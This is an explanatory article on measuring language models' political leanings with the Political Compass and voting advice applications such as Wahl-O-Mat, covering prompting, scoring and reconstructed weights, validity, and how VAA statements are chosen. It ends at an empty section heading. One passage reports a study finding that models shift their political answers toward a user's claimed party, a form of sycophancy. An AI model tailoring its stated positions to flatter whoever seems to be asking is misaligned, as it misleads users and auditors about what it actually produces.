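# Measuring the political leanings of language models with voting advice applications and with the Political Compass

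## Political questionnaires and language models: the background

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models, and they will usually give some kind of answer to a political question, such as whether landlords should be free to raise rents. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to find out whether these answers lean to one side of politics. A common method, borrowed from research on people, is to give the model a questionnaire and score its answers.

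Much of the research on the political leanings of language models uses two kinds of questionnaire. One is the ideological self-test, mainly the Political Compass, which places the respondent on a map with two axes. The other is the voting advice application (VAA), an election tool that compares a user's answers to policy statements with those of parties or candidates.

People want to measure the political leanings of language models because many voters now get information from them. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, cite research that found weekly use of generative AI for finding information was 24%, double the year before, and an estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI during the 2024 British general election. Companies also use models in news summaries and content moderation. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital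 spectrum*, worry that a consistent slant in these uses could change which views users consider moderate.

A more technical reason to use questionnaires is that developers keep retraining their models, and a questionnaire is an easy way to compare a model before and after. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 200 economics questions with factually defensible, right-leaning answers, and its economic score on the Political Compass moved more than four points to the right on a 20-point scale. The comparison can be useful even if nobody trusts the absolute scores, as long as the researchers use the same test both times.

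### The two questionnaires

The political journalist Wayne Brittenden put the Political Compass online in December 2000. The free website presents 62 propositions, and visitors respond to each with one of four answers, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. An unpublished formula turns the answers into two numbers between −10 and +10. The economic number runs from left (some collective body, such as the state, should run the economy) to right (competing individuals and firms should). The social number runs from libertarian to authoritarian, according to how much personal freedom the respondent would allow. The test has two axes because someone can want both a large welfare state and strict policing, a combination that a single left–right line can't represent well.

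The original voting advice application, the Dutch StemWijzer, began in 1989 as a booklet. According to ProDemos' *About the StemWijzer*, voters went through 60 citations from election platforms and used a scoring table to find the party that best matched their views. It went online in 1998, when 6,500 voters used it; at the 2021 general election people consulted it 7.8 million times. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) licensed the tool in 2002 for its own version, Wahl-O-Mat. According to bpb's *VoteMatch Europe*, 14 partner organisations in Europe have related applications. StemWijzer now has 30 statements, which the user answers with agree, disagree or no opinion. It compares these answers with the parties' recorded positions and produces what Ladner and Pianzola, in *Voting Advice Applications*, describe as a ranked list of the best-matching parties or candidates.

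One item from each kind of questionnaire shows how they differ. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' political values, reproduces a Political Compass proposition about national pride. The voting advice application statement, translated from German, is the first in Wahl-O-Mat's *Vergleich der Positionen* (2021), the official comparison of party positions for that year's federal election.

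| | Political Compass | Wahl-O-Mat, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Nobody chooses a country of birth, "so it's foolish to be proud of it" | A general speed limit should apply on all motorways |
| Possible answers | Strongly disagree, disagree, agree, strongly agree | Agree, neutral, disagree |
| What the answer counts towards | One end of an axis, as the test's author decided | Agreement with each party, depending on that party's own answer |
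| Result | Two coordinates | A percentage for every party |

The German parliament could pass the speed limit into law, but it could not legislate the proposition about pride, and parties do not submit official answers to that proposition. Somebody therefore has to decide what agreeing with it means politically, which is called keying the item. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, preferred VAA statements to the Political Compass partly for this reason. They argue that comparing models with real parties is less biased because it does not depend on the questionnaire designer's view of what is left and right. The argument is attractive, but the VAA's publisher still has to choose the statements.

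### How a model fills in a questionnaire

A person fills in a questionnaire by reading the items and ticking boxes. To give the questionnaire to a language model, a researcher has to turn each item into a prompt (the text that the model receives) and then match the model's response to one of the answer options.

The prompt contains the item, an instruction and the permitted answers, often with a letter or number in front of each. Many studies use a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the listed answers and may not decline to answer or qualify its choice. The instruction varies a good deal. Ceron and colleagues used personal versions, which ask the model whether it agrees, and impersonal ones, which tell it to classify the statement as, for example, favorable or detrimental. Some researchers also send each item separately. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation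 of Large Language Models* (2026), each of the 62 propositions goes to the model in its own call with only the instructions, so the model, unlike a human respondent, answers without access to the earlier questions.

Researchers must then convert the model's reply into one of the permitted answers. The simplest way is to let the model write freely and search its text for an answer. Ceron and colleagues collected 30 replies to every prompt, because a model's answer to the same prompt can vary between runs. A simple program took the first answer label in each reply, reversed it if it was negated ("not favorable"), and recorded a position for or against. They left out unclear replies such as "I don't know".

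It is also possible to skip the writing. At each step a language model computes a number for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a higher number means a likelier token. Debevc and colleagues read off the numbers for the four answer keys alone and convert them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}+e^{z_4}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's number for answer $i$. If the four numbers are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The method is exactly repeatable, and it shows how close the second most likely answer was to the first. But it ignores any likelihood the model gave to text outside the four keys, including the opening words of a refusal. A model that would almost certainly have declined to answer is therefore still recorded as answering every question.

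As a compromise, the researcher can let the model answer freely before it chooses an option. Debevc and colleagues ran a version in English in which the model wrote a free answer to the proposition and was then instructed, through a short addition to the prompt, to choose which of the four options fitted that answer best. This lets the model hedge or reframe the proposition before choosing. The coordinates differed systematically from those of the direct choice, so the way of collecting answers affects the result.

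The order of the options also affects the answers, since models tend to favour certain letters or positions whatever the content. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a respondent who always chose the first option on the Political Compass, "strongly disagree", would score zero on the economic axis and 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of the social axis. Careful studies therefore present the options in more than one order and average the results.

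The last step is scoring. The Political Compass places the answers on two axes chosen by its makers, while Wahl-O-Mat compares them with the answers of real parties. Graham and colleagues illustrate the difference well because they gave GPT-4.1 both questionnaires in nearly the same way. They labelled the options with letters, presented every item with the options in both orders, and averaged the probabilities of the letters. For the Political Compass, they submitted the most likely answer to each of the 62 propositions to the website, which placed the model at −8.38 on the economic axis and −8.10 on the social axis, far into the left-libertarian corner. For Wahl-O-Mat, they used the German text of the 2021 edition, which Hartmann and colleagues had also given to ChatGPT in 2023, and compared the model's answers with those of the parties. GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens (86.1%), then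 with the Left party (82.8%), and least with the far-right Alternative for Germany, or AfD (24.2%). Both results suggest that the model leans left.

### Leaning, worldview, reliability and validity

Results like these describe a model's political leaning, its tendency to give answers closer to one political side or party than to others. A leaning combines the model's answers to many statements. An agreement of 86.1% between GPT-4.1 and the Greens means that they differ on some statements, but readers can't tell from the percentage which ones they are or whether they concern the same subject.

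Ceron and colleagues count a model as politically biased if it reliably takes sides on individual statements. They reserve the word "worldview" for a model that also takes consistent positions, both on related statements within one policy issue and across issues. The larger models in their study, from the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, sided mostly with left-leaning parties and favoured environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society. These models leaned left but did not have a left worldview, because they also favoured law-and-order measures, which are usually associated with the right, and took no clear position on migration.

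Two more terms, reliability and validity, come from psychological testing. An outdoor thermometer that gives the same reading at noon, a minute later, and when someone turns it upside down is reliable. But even a reliable thermometer is not a valid measure of the air temperature if it hangs in full sun, because the sunlight heats the thermometer.

A model is reliable if it takes the same position when the wording, order or format of a question changes but the meaning does not. Ceron and colleagues check this by rewording each statement, swapping the order of the answer labels and repeating the prompt. They also negate each statement, in which case a reliable model must reverse its answer. Without the negated statements, a model that answered "agree" to everything would pass as reliable, even though its answers reflected no political position.

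A score is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure, which here is a political leaning that also shows outside the questionnaire, for instance when somebody asks for a summary of a tax bill. A reliable score may still be invalid, but an unreliable one has little chance of being valid, because a score that changes with the order of the answer options mostly reflects that order.

Even a reliable and valid score would not show that the model believes anything. Debevc and colleagues write that, after they average out the effects of letters and positions, a coordinate away from the centre is "not guaranteed to be a political belief", although it does reflect a statistical tendency tied to the content of the propositions. A coordinate near the centre is even weaker evidence of belief, because random guessing also produces one.

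The answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) makes this claim in its title, where sycophancy means telling people what they would like to hear. The experiment gave six models the same questions, including all 62 propositions of the Political Compass. Some prompts contained only the question, while others began with a line in which the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. If the claim is right, a score from prompts containing only the question partly reflects how the model responds to the kind of person it infers is testing it.

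### Three uses of voting advice data

Studies that involve both VAAs and language models do not all measure a leaning, and it is easy to mix them up.

Researchers measure a model's political leaning by having it give its own answers to a questionnaire. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the 75 questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, and then compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of the Swiss National Council. The models needed no information about these politicians because Barmettler made the comparison afterwards.

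A model's knowledge of party positions is separate from its own political leanings. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested this knowledge in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for choosing models for German public administration. They asked 39 models how each party had answered Wahl-O-Mat statements, covering 4,788 answers by 64 parties at the four federal elections from 2013 to 2025. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini did best, with 67.1% correct, where blind guessing among three answers would give about a third. Most of the models were open-weight, so the figure is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Dalerci and colleagues deliberately avoided asking for the model's own position. High accuracy on this test should not be read as sympathy, since a model could recite the AfD's positions perfectly and agree with none of them.

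A model can also advise voters directly, as a VAA does. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. The voters' opinions came from an election survey, not a VAA. Gemini received each person's views on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them, and had to name a party. For just under 70% of respondents, it chose the same party as a conventional matching formula that used experts' placements of the parties. However, Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of the sample and Die Linke (the Left party) to 2%, while the formula recommended the AfD to about 20% and Die Linke to 5%.

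Gemini's surplus of AfD recommendations is not evidence that it leans the opposite way from GPT-4.1, which was close to the Greens. Gemini was working from the voters' opinions, and the surplus could come from where it places the parties. For example, Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may treat the Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would lead it to recommend the AfD to voters who oppose immigration. Finding out which party Gemini's own answers come closest to would require giving it the questionnaire.

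## How the Political Compass turns answers into two coordinates

Two-axis political charts are older than the Political Compass. Maurice Bryson and William McDill published one in the *Rampart Journal of Individualist Thought* in 1968, Stuart Christie and Albert Meltzer published another in *The Floodgates of Anarchy* in 1970, and the American libertarian David Nolan devised the Nolan chart. On these charts, the familiar political positions lie along the diagonals. Wayne Brittenden's website, the Political Compass, puts them on the axes, with left and right on the horizontal axis and authoritarian and libertarian on the vertical.

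The makers of The Political Compass, who date their project to 2001, justify the vertical axis with the example of France's National Front. The party is commonly called far right, but its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the French Socialists', and the makers see its extremism in its social attitudes. They acknowledge a debt to Wilhelm Reich, Hans Eysenck and Theodor Adorno, who wrote on the psychology of politics. On their "about" page, they also promise a test that applies to all democracies and is no "fly-by-night election-time survey", which explains why so few of the propositions concern a bill that a particular parliament might pass.

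*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) lists the test's 62 propositions by topic: 7 on the respondent's country and the world, 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values, 12 on wider society, 5 on religion and 6 on sex. Each is a single sentence, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" or "all authority should be questioned". The test offers no neutral answer, so a respondent who has no view still has to agree or disagree.

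*Political Comapss 測驗*, a set of English-study notes in Chinese, reproduces the test's preface, in which the makers insist that "this isn't a survey". They explain that some propositions are intentionally vague because the test is meant to measure "feelings and prejudices rather than detailed opinions on policy". They also mix extreme propositions with moderate ones. A moderate left-winger will agree with a mild left-wing proposition but reject an extreme one. These two answers move the score in opposite directions, so this person ends up nearer the centre than someone who agrees with both.

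### Working out the hidden weights

The Political Compass does not publish its scoring formula, so a researcher who wants to score thousands of questionnaires has to submit each one to the website or work out the formula from the site's results. Debevc and colleagues worked out the formula by submitting 372 questionnaires with random answers to all 62 propositions and recording the two coordinates the site returned for each. Because the random answers varied each item independently of the others, they could separate the effect of one item from the effects of the rest.

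They then assumed that each answer adds a fixed number of points to a coordinate, whatever the respondent answers elsewhere:

$$C = c + \sum_{q=1}^{62} w_q(a_q)$$

Here $C$ is one of the two coordinates, $a_q$ is the answer to proposition $q$, $w_q(a_q)$ is the number of points that this answer adds or subtracts, and $c$ is a constant. With four possible answers to each of 62 propositions, there are 248 point values for each axis. The data can determine the differences between the four answers to a proposition, but not the individual values. If every answer to one proposition were worth 0.1 points more and the constant were 0.1 points lower, all respondents would keep the same scores. The differences are enough for scoring, and three per proposition plus the constant make 187 unknowns, so a few hundred questionnaires are enough to find them.

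The researchers simplified the model once they saw the pattern of the weights. On some items the four answers were spaced symmetrically, with "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" equally far from the middle, so two numbers were enough to describe the item. On the other items they kept only the answers whose weight was clearly different from zero. This left 50 numbers for the economic axis and 112 for the social axis. Two numbers per item would have given a smaller total, so the spacing must be irregular on many items. Scoring the answers as −2, −1, 1 and 2 will therefore not reproduce the site's results exactly.

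To check the model, they fitted it to 322 of the questionnaires and used it to predict the coordinates of the other 50. The typical error was 0.0034 points on the economic axis and 0.0033 on the social axis, on scales that are 20 points long. The site gives coordinates to two decimal places, and rounding alone would produce an error of about 0.003, so it accounts for nearly all of the error. If the site gave extra points for particular combinations of answers, a simple sum would have had larger errors. However, random questionnaires rarely land far from the centre, so this is weaker evidence about how the site treats very one-sided ones.

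### What the weights look like

The reconstruction shows two axes of the same length with very different numbers of items behind them.

| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Items that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average movement between the two extreme answers | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
| Smallest and largest movement | 0.75 and 1.38 points | 0.36 and 0.57 points |
| Variance of the score under random answering | 3.91 | 1.54 |
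| How the items split by the direction in which agreement counts | 9 and 9 | 12 and 31 |

No proposition counts towards both axes, and one counts towards neither, the claim that a real free market needs limits on the power of large multinationals to form monopolies. Debevc and colleagues tried all four answers to it on the website, and none changed the coordinates. The test's makers do not explain why, but a socialist and a free-market liberal could both agree with this proposition, so it would not separate them well. In an earlier reconstruction, Gurgurov and colleagues counted 17 economic and 45 social items. Apart from the monopoly proposition, the two reconstructions differ on one item.

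The topic headings are only a rough guide to which score a proposition affects. The section on the economy contains 14 propositions, but 18 affect the economic score, so at least four of those come from other sections.

An economic answer moves the score more than twice as far as a social one because both axes span 20 points, but the economic axis has 18 items and the social axis has 43. Dividing the 20 points equally gives 1.11 points per economic item and 0.47 per social item. The difference doesn't mean that the makers consider economics more important.

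The difference matters when comparing two versions of a model. If the old version strongly disagreed with three right-wing economic propositions, the new version strongly agrees with them, and all other answers are the same, the economic coordinate moves 3 × 1.11, or about 3.3 points, to the right, assuming average weights. Reversing three social answers in the same way would move the social coordinate only 3 × 0.47, or about 1.4 points. The first change looks much larger on the map, although the model reversed three answers in both cases. The size of the economic shift also depends on which three items are reversed, and ranges from about 2.3 to 4.1 points.

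Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's economic score by more than four points. Completely reversing the answers to roughly four items would produce a shift of that size, as would smaller changes to more answers.

The economic score is also noisier because it has fewer items, each with more weight. When answers are random, its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is about 2.5 times that of the social score. Most of this difference comes from the item counts. If $n$ items share a fixed 20 points, each has a weight proportional to $1/n$ and contributes a variance proportional to $1/n^2$. The variance of their sum is then proportional to $1/n$, so the ratio of the economic variance to the social variance should be about 43/18, or 2.4.

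### What a score near the centre means

A respondent who picks answers at random will on average land at the origin, (0, 0), because two of the four answers to every item count towards one side and two towards the other.

A single set of random answers will usually miss the origin. The variances in the table correspond to standard deviations of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. *Testing the Political Compass*, an undated personal web page, reports coordinates of −1.63 and −0.87 for random answers. Both are less than one standard deviation from zero, so a perfectly balanced test would often produce similar results. The page's author instead suspected that the test was built to draw people into the left-libertarian quarter of the map.

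Constant agreement has no effect on the economic axis, because agreeing counts towards the left on nine items and towards the right on the other nine. A model that agreed with everything would therefore look like an economic centrist, even though it had endorsed both sides of nearly every economic argument in the test.

On the social axis, agreeing moves the score in one direction on 31 items and in the other direction on 12. An average social item moves the score about 0.23 points to either side of the middle, so the 19 items that don't cancel out should put a respondent who gives every item the same answer about 4.5 points from the centre.

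This fits the size of the 4.36 points that Debevc and colleagues calculated for a respondent who always strongly disagrees, but they probably got the direction wrong in calling it authoritarian. Agreeing with the propositions about racial superiority and the efficiency of a one-party state is plainly the authoritarian answer. When the researchers added an instruction to accept each proposition's premise, agreement with these two rose, and the social score moved towards the authoritarian end in all 12 model variants they tested. An experiment by Röttger and colleagues provides independent evidence. They compared two models' multiple-choice answers with their free-text answers. On about a third of the propositions, the models agreed in multiple choice but disagreed in free text, and they never switched the other way. Most of the changes on social items (84.6% for GPT-3.5 and 69.2% for a Mistral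 model) moved the score towards the libertarian end.

The always-agree baseline, the score of an imaginary respondent who agrees with every item, therefore most likely lies well inside the authoritarian half of the map, and a respondent who rejects every item would look libertarian. This makes libertarian scores harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to reject sweeping statements on any topic will score as more libertarian for doing so.

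A model can score near the centre for several reasons. It may be moderate and choose mild answers throughout. It may hold strong views that cancel out, for example by giving nine strongly left and nine strongly right answers on the economic items. It may also answer without regard to the content of the items. A model that always picks the first option or the letter A will land at the origin if its results are averaged over different orders of the options.

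Some of these cases can be distinguished by looking at the individual answers. Debevc and colleagues computed the share of items on which a model's most likely answer was one of the two strong options, and the share on which it pointed towards the left or libertarian end. Random answers would give 50% for both on average. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of their eight models, landed near the origin, but it chose strong answers on almost 80% of the items, which a moderate would not do. Its answers pointed left or libertarian 50% of the time, as expected by chance. It would be wrong to call this model a centrist, because its answers have no detectable connection with what the propositions say.

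The much larger Gemma 3 27B instead gave milder answers when the researchers told it to answer as a centrist. Its share of strong answers fell from around 60% to around 25%, but the direction of its answers hardly changed. About 70% of its social answers were libertarian with or without the instruction, and the left-wing share of its economic answers fell only from 71% to 64%. Milder answers pull a score towards the centre even when the model keeps taking the same sides. Distance from the centre therefore depends on both how consistently a model takes one side and how strongly it answers, and a reader cannot separate the two from the coordinates alone.

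The centre is not the position of the average voter either. Debevc and colleagues see no reason to assume that (0, 0) matches the average opinion of any present-day public, and mainstream views may have quite different coordinates in different countries. The makers of The Political Compass reject the suggestion that they should narrow the scale to follow "prevailing political winds". A model with an economic score of −4 is thus to the left of a point that the test's makers fixed about 25 years ago. To find out whether it is also to the left of German or American voters, somebody would have to give those voters the same test.

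### Objections to the questionnaire, and why researchers still use it

*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Political Compass is not a scientific instrument. There is little documentation of how its makers developed the propositions, or of how and on whom they tested them beforehand. Without this information, nobody outside the project can judge whether a proposition measures what it should, even if they know the scoring formula. They cannot tell whether respondents understood it as its author meant it, or whether people on the left and the right answer it differently.

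Faulborn and colleagues also object that some propositions seem irrelevant to politics, citing "Astrology accurately explains many things". The reconstruction strengthens this objection because every proposition except the one about monopolies has some weight. Changing the astrology answer from one extreme to the other must therefore move a coordinate by at least 0.36 points.

Other propositions are loaded, meaning that their wording steers people towards one answer. One, for example, concerns whether globalisation, if it is inevitable, should primarily serve humanity or the interests of transnational corporations, and few people of any party would choose the corporations. As early as June 2001, the British journalist Tom Utley complained in the *Daily Telegraph* that many of the items were impossible to answer properly with only four options.

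In their preface, the makers call the vagueness intentional and say they want quick reactions rather than considered opinions. This may be reasonable for a person, whose first reaction can reveal a prejudice that a careful answer would hide. It is much less clear what would count as a quick reaction in a language model, or why a vague sentence would bring it out better than a precise one.

Another problem is that the social axis combines racial superiority, astrology, criminal punishment, religion and sex into one measure of personal freedom. Debevc and colleagues asked models to play an authoritarian left-winger. Leaving out the smallest model, about 74% of the economic answers moved left as requested, but only 48% of the social answers were authoritarian, which is no better than chance. In this role, Gemma 3 27B rejected the claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality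 and class solidarity. An authoritarian socialist could plausibly say this, yet the test counts it as libertarian. The researchers cannot tell whether the questionnaire or the models' training explains the overall pattern, but the example suggests that the questionnaire is at least part of the explanation.

As far as Debevc and colleagues know, nobody has substantially revised the test's propositions or weights since 2001. Some issues that once divided left from right may no longer do so, and newer disputes are missing. For example, one proposition is that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime. Agreeing with it is less daring now that countries such as Uruguay have legalised the drug.

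The lack of revision does help with comparisons over time, because scores from 2023 and 2026 are based on the same propositions and weights. The site offers the questionnaire in 14 languages. By February 2024, Röttger and colleagues had found 12 studies that applied it to language models, all of them to some version of GPT-3.5. They severely criticize such tests, but chose the Political Compass for their own experiments because it was widely used and typical. They consider the alternatives even more doubtful. For example, a website that offers a test to show which of seven Greek gods the visitor most resembles also offers a "political coordinates test" that several studies had used.

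The other practical argument for having models choose one of four options is that it takes very little computation. For *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven models each complete the test in the roles of 200,000 invented people, first without a political label and then with each of two opposing ones, which produced more than 260 million answers. The study would have been impractical if the models had written a paragraph for each answer. The researchers concede that a fixed format loses much of the complexity of political beliefs, and they present their results as positions on this particular test.

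They also defend the test by citing 2024 work by David Rozado, which found that models lean in a consistent direction across different tests. This agreement supports the test because a quirk of one questionnaire should not reappear in others written independently. The support is weaker where the tests have the same format. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that the wording of the prompt shifts scores on both the Political Compass and a similar online test called 8 Values, so agreement between those two could partly reflect a common flaw.

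Even when a model consistently leans one way, the test may not show accurately how far it leans. Faulborn and colleagues compared the 62 propositions with 27 statements drawn from the World Values Survey, which researchers have used for decades. They labelled every statement as left or right themselves and counted them all equally, without using the website's weights. Models trained to follow instructions generally leaned left, but for some models, including GPT-3.5, the Political Compass propositions exaggerated the leaning. This is a good reason to trust which side of the map such a model lands on more than how far it is from the centre.

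## How voting advice applications choose statements and collect party answers

Publishers of voting advice applications write new statements for every election, whereas the Political Compass has kept nearly the same propositions since 2001. Researchers who give a model the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat therefore measure how closely its answers match those that German parties gave that year on 38 policies disputed at the time.

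Agreement of this kind is narrower than an ideology because a VAA records only positions, not the reasons that connect them. Marschall and Schrenk (2021) point out in *Der Wahl-O-Mat im „Superwahljahr“* that parties can take the same side for entirely different reasons. For example, a pacifist party and a nationalist party might both oppose sending weapons abroad, and a user who also opposes it moves closer to both.

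The result does not predict a vote either. Marschall, who studies the tool at the University of Düsseldorf, and Schrenk, who works for its publisher, bpb, conclude that the result can differ from the user's eventual vote, and sometimes has to. The statements cover only part of politics and may miss the issue a voter cares about most. They also leave out the candidates' personalities and tactical considerations, such as not wanting to waste a vote on a party with no chance of entering parliament.

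According to a survey cited in *Bundestag election* (2025), an article about the Wahl-O-Mat, more than 90% of the tool's users already had a general idea of whom they would vote for. They mainly wanted to review their own preferences and see how the parties differ. A loyal Social Democrat can get the Greens as the top match and still vote for the Social Democrats. A language model has no vote or party membership, so GPT-4.1's high agreement with the Greens means only that the two gave similar answers to the 2021 statements.

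### From a draft to a published statement

Marschall and Schrenk give "VAT should be lowered" as an example of a Wahl-O-Mat statement. Such statements must pass several rounds of selection before voters see them.

Work on the statements begins in a workshop about three months before the election. The publisher invites 20 to 25 young and first-time voters, who look for topics in party programmes and current debates, according to *In use millions of times* by 3pc, the agency that designs the website. In a workshop programme from bpb, the participants spend most of their time identifying political disputes and turning them into statements, and use the last morning to choose which statements to keep. The VAT statement would probably start as a promise in a party's manifesto.

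About 20 young voters, aged 18 to 26, took part in the editorial process for the 2025 federal election. The process involved 36 people in all, including experts from universities and civic education, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 geht online* (2025). Marschall (2025) writes in *Der Wahl-O-Mat im Lichte der Bundestagswahl 2025* that his research team prepares the workshops, takes part in them and does some of the quality control. The people who know the tool best therefore also help make it, and most descriptions of the process come from them or the publisher.

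The group writes around 100 statements and cuts them to about 80. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, the criteria for this cut are clarity of meaning, political relevance, precision, comprehensibility and balance between the parties. The VAT statement would do well on most of these, although "lowered" doesn't specify by how much.

The publisher then sends the long list to the parties. Each party chooses agree, disagree or neutral for every statement and can add a short explanation, which users can read after seeing their result. Political scientists check the answers and ask the party to revise an answer if they find a discrepancy. The party's leadership has to authorise the final version.

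Parties can decline to take part. In the 2024 Brandenburg state election, 13 of the 14 parties and groups on the ballot answered and the German Communist Party did not, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat für Landtagswahl in Brandenburg ab sofort online* (2024). All 29 parties answered in the 2025 federal election.

The editors choose the final set only after the parties have answered. They use a statistical procedure to find statements on which the parties' answers differ too little, and drop them. If nearly every party had wanted to lower VAT, the editors would have dropped that statement, however important the tax was in the campaign. In a second workshop, they choose 38 of the remaining statements, spread them across the policy fields and put them in order.

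The editors use 38 statements as a compromise between informing users and keeping their attention. The first edition, in 2002, had 27, and Gröf and Rimmek wrote that, from experience, they advised against going above 30. By 2009 the editors had raised the number to 38, which users need less than ten minutes on average to answer. Marschall and Schrenk concede that more statements would inform people better but make the tool less appealing. Researchers testing a language model don't have to hold its attention, so they can give it several editions in a row. But the parties' answers then come from different years, and some parties will have changed their positions in between.

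### What the builders look for

Builders in other countries follow similar rules. Van Camp, Lefevere and Walgrave, in *The content and formulation of statements in Voting Advice Applications*, collected the published guidelines of eight of them. The builders want statements on issues that matter in the campaign and that the next parliament will deal with, and most also want to cover a wide range of policy fields. Van Camp and colleagues add the standards of survey research, above all that the wording must be clear and concrete. A user and a party who agree that all nuclear power plants should close by a certain date want the same thing, but they could both agree that "environmental pollution should be tackled" and still want opposite policies.

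Most builders also require each statement to divide the parties. The makers of Doe de Stemtest, a Belgian application, consider a statement useless if all parties agree on it, because it does not help match a user to any of them. Vote Compass, which began in Canada, looks for statements that divide voters as well as parties.

This rule makes sense for someone choosing between parties, but it removes information that matters for measuring a language model. If every party in a country wants to keep public health insurance, the VAA will include no statement about it, and a model that would abolish it gets the same scores as a model that would keep it. A VAA can therefore show where a model stands among one country's parties, but not whether the model agrees with the positions they all share, or whether those parties are all to the left or right of the parties in another country.

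According to the foreword to Graichen (2021), a book about how informative the Wahl-O-Mat is, the tool places parties further apart than other methods do because its editors prefer statements that divide them. This preference should also increase the measured distance between a party and a model. GPT-4.1's low agreement with the AfD was measured on policies chosen because parties disagree about them. Agreement would probably be higher on a random sample of a parliament's business, much of which is routine.

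### Who answers for the party

StemWijzer and the Wahl-O-Mat ask parties for their positions, but other applications determine them in different ways. The table compares five tools. The statement counts, except the Wahl-O-Mat's, come from the list of applications in Van Camp and colleagues, which ends in 2012.

| Tool and edition | Where the positions come from | Statements | What the user gets |
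|---|---|---|---|
| StemWijzer, Netherlands, 2012 | The parties | 30 | Ranked list |
| Wahl-O-Mat, Germany, 2025 | The parties, with a check by political scientists | 38 | Ranked list |
| Smartvote, Switzerland, 2011 | Individual candidates | 75 | Ranked list and a chart of policy fields |
| Kieskompas, Netherlands, 2012 | Election programmes | 30 | Ranked list and a map |
| Vote Compass, Canada, 2011 | Researchers, from public statements | 30 | Ranked list and a map |

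Smartvote asks candidates because the Swiss can vote for individuals. To get a party's position, a researcher has to combine its candidates' answers, as Van Camp and colleagues did. Those answers also show how much the members of a party disagree. The Wahl-O-Mat gives only each party's official answers, so a comparison with them cannot show when a model that looks distant from a party is close to one of its wings. Barmettler's comparison of models with individual Swiss members of parliament can reveal such cases.

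Kieskompas, a Dutch tool, works out parties' answers from their election programmes. It can therefore include a party that never replies, but when a programme does not mention a policy, somebody has to infer the answer or leave a gap. Party Check (2025), a German application that 50,000 people used before the 2025 federal election, relies on political scientists to place the parties. Its makers present this as a complement to the Wahl-O-Mat, which uses the parties' official answers.

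In the Wahl-O-Mat, each party decides its own answers, and the political scientists can only ask for a revision. Vote Compass, made by Vox Pop Labs, also relies on outside coders. According to the company's *Methodenbericht Wahl Navi*, which describes its German tool, researchers code each party's position from public statements and also question the party directly. A party that objects to the coding can submit evidence, and an advisory board decides any cases still in dispute. A Wahl-O-Mat result therefore measures agreement with the positions a party claims to hold, rather than with those the available evidence supports, as in Vote Compass. These positions will usually be the same, but they may differ on statements that embarrass a party.

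European elections are more complicated because parties from many countries compete for seats in one parliament. The Wahl-O-Mat avoids this problem by covering only the parties that stand in Germany. The EU Profiler, built for the 2009 European election, instead used a common questionnaire for parties across the continent. Its makers called the selection of statements the most critical part of the work, and it is harder across borders. For example, German parties disagree about a motorway speed limit, but a statement proposing one would be pointless in a country that has had one for decades. A common questionnaire lets researchers compare one set of a model's answers with parties from many countries, which a national tool does not allow.

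### Answer scales and the neutral option

The tools also differ in how many answers they offer. Austria's Wahlkabine has two, for and against. StemWijzer and the Wahl-O-Mat have used three, the Finnish broadcaster YLE has used four with no neutral option, and Kieskompas and Vote Compass have used five. A longer scale records how strongly someone holds a position. On a three-point scale, a party that has made a tax cut the centre of its campaign gives the same answer as a party that would mildly welcome one.

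The middle answer is hard to interpret. A party may choose "neutral" because it wants a compromise, because its members are divided, or because it would lose votes by agreeing or disagreeing. Users of the Wahl-O-Mat can also skip a statement, which removes it from the comparison with each party, whereas a neutral answer still counts.

Researchers who test language models need to preserve this difference, because a model that declines to take sides is closer to skipping the statement than to answering "neutral". If they record every refusal as neutral, the model will appear to agree with the parties that chose the middle answer most often. Forcing the model to agree or disagree avoids this mistake but gives it fewer possible answers than the parties had.

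The Wahl-O-Mat shows no background information while people are answering because, as Marschall and Schrenk explain, the publisher does not want to influence them. German voters will often know whether a policy is already in force, or can look it up, but a language model has to rely on its training text, which may be some years out of date. If a model is asked whether VAT should be lowered, its answer may be based on a different rate from the one the parties had in mind.

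### What a comparison of 26 applications found

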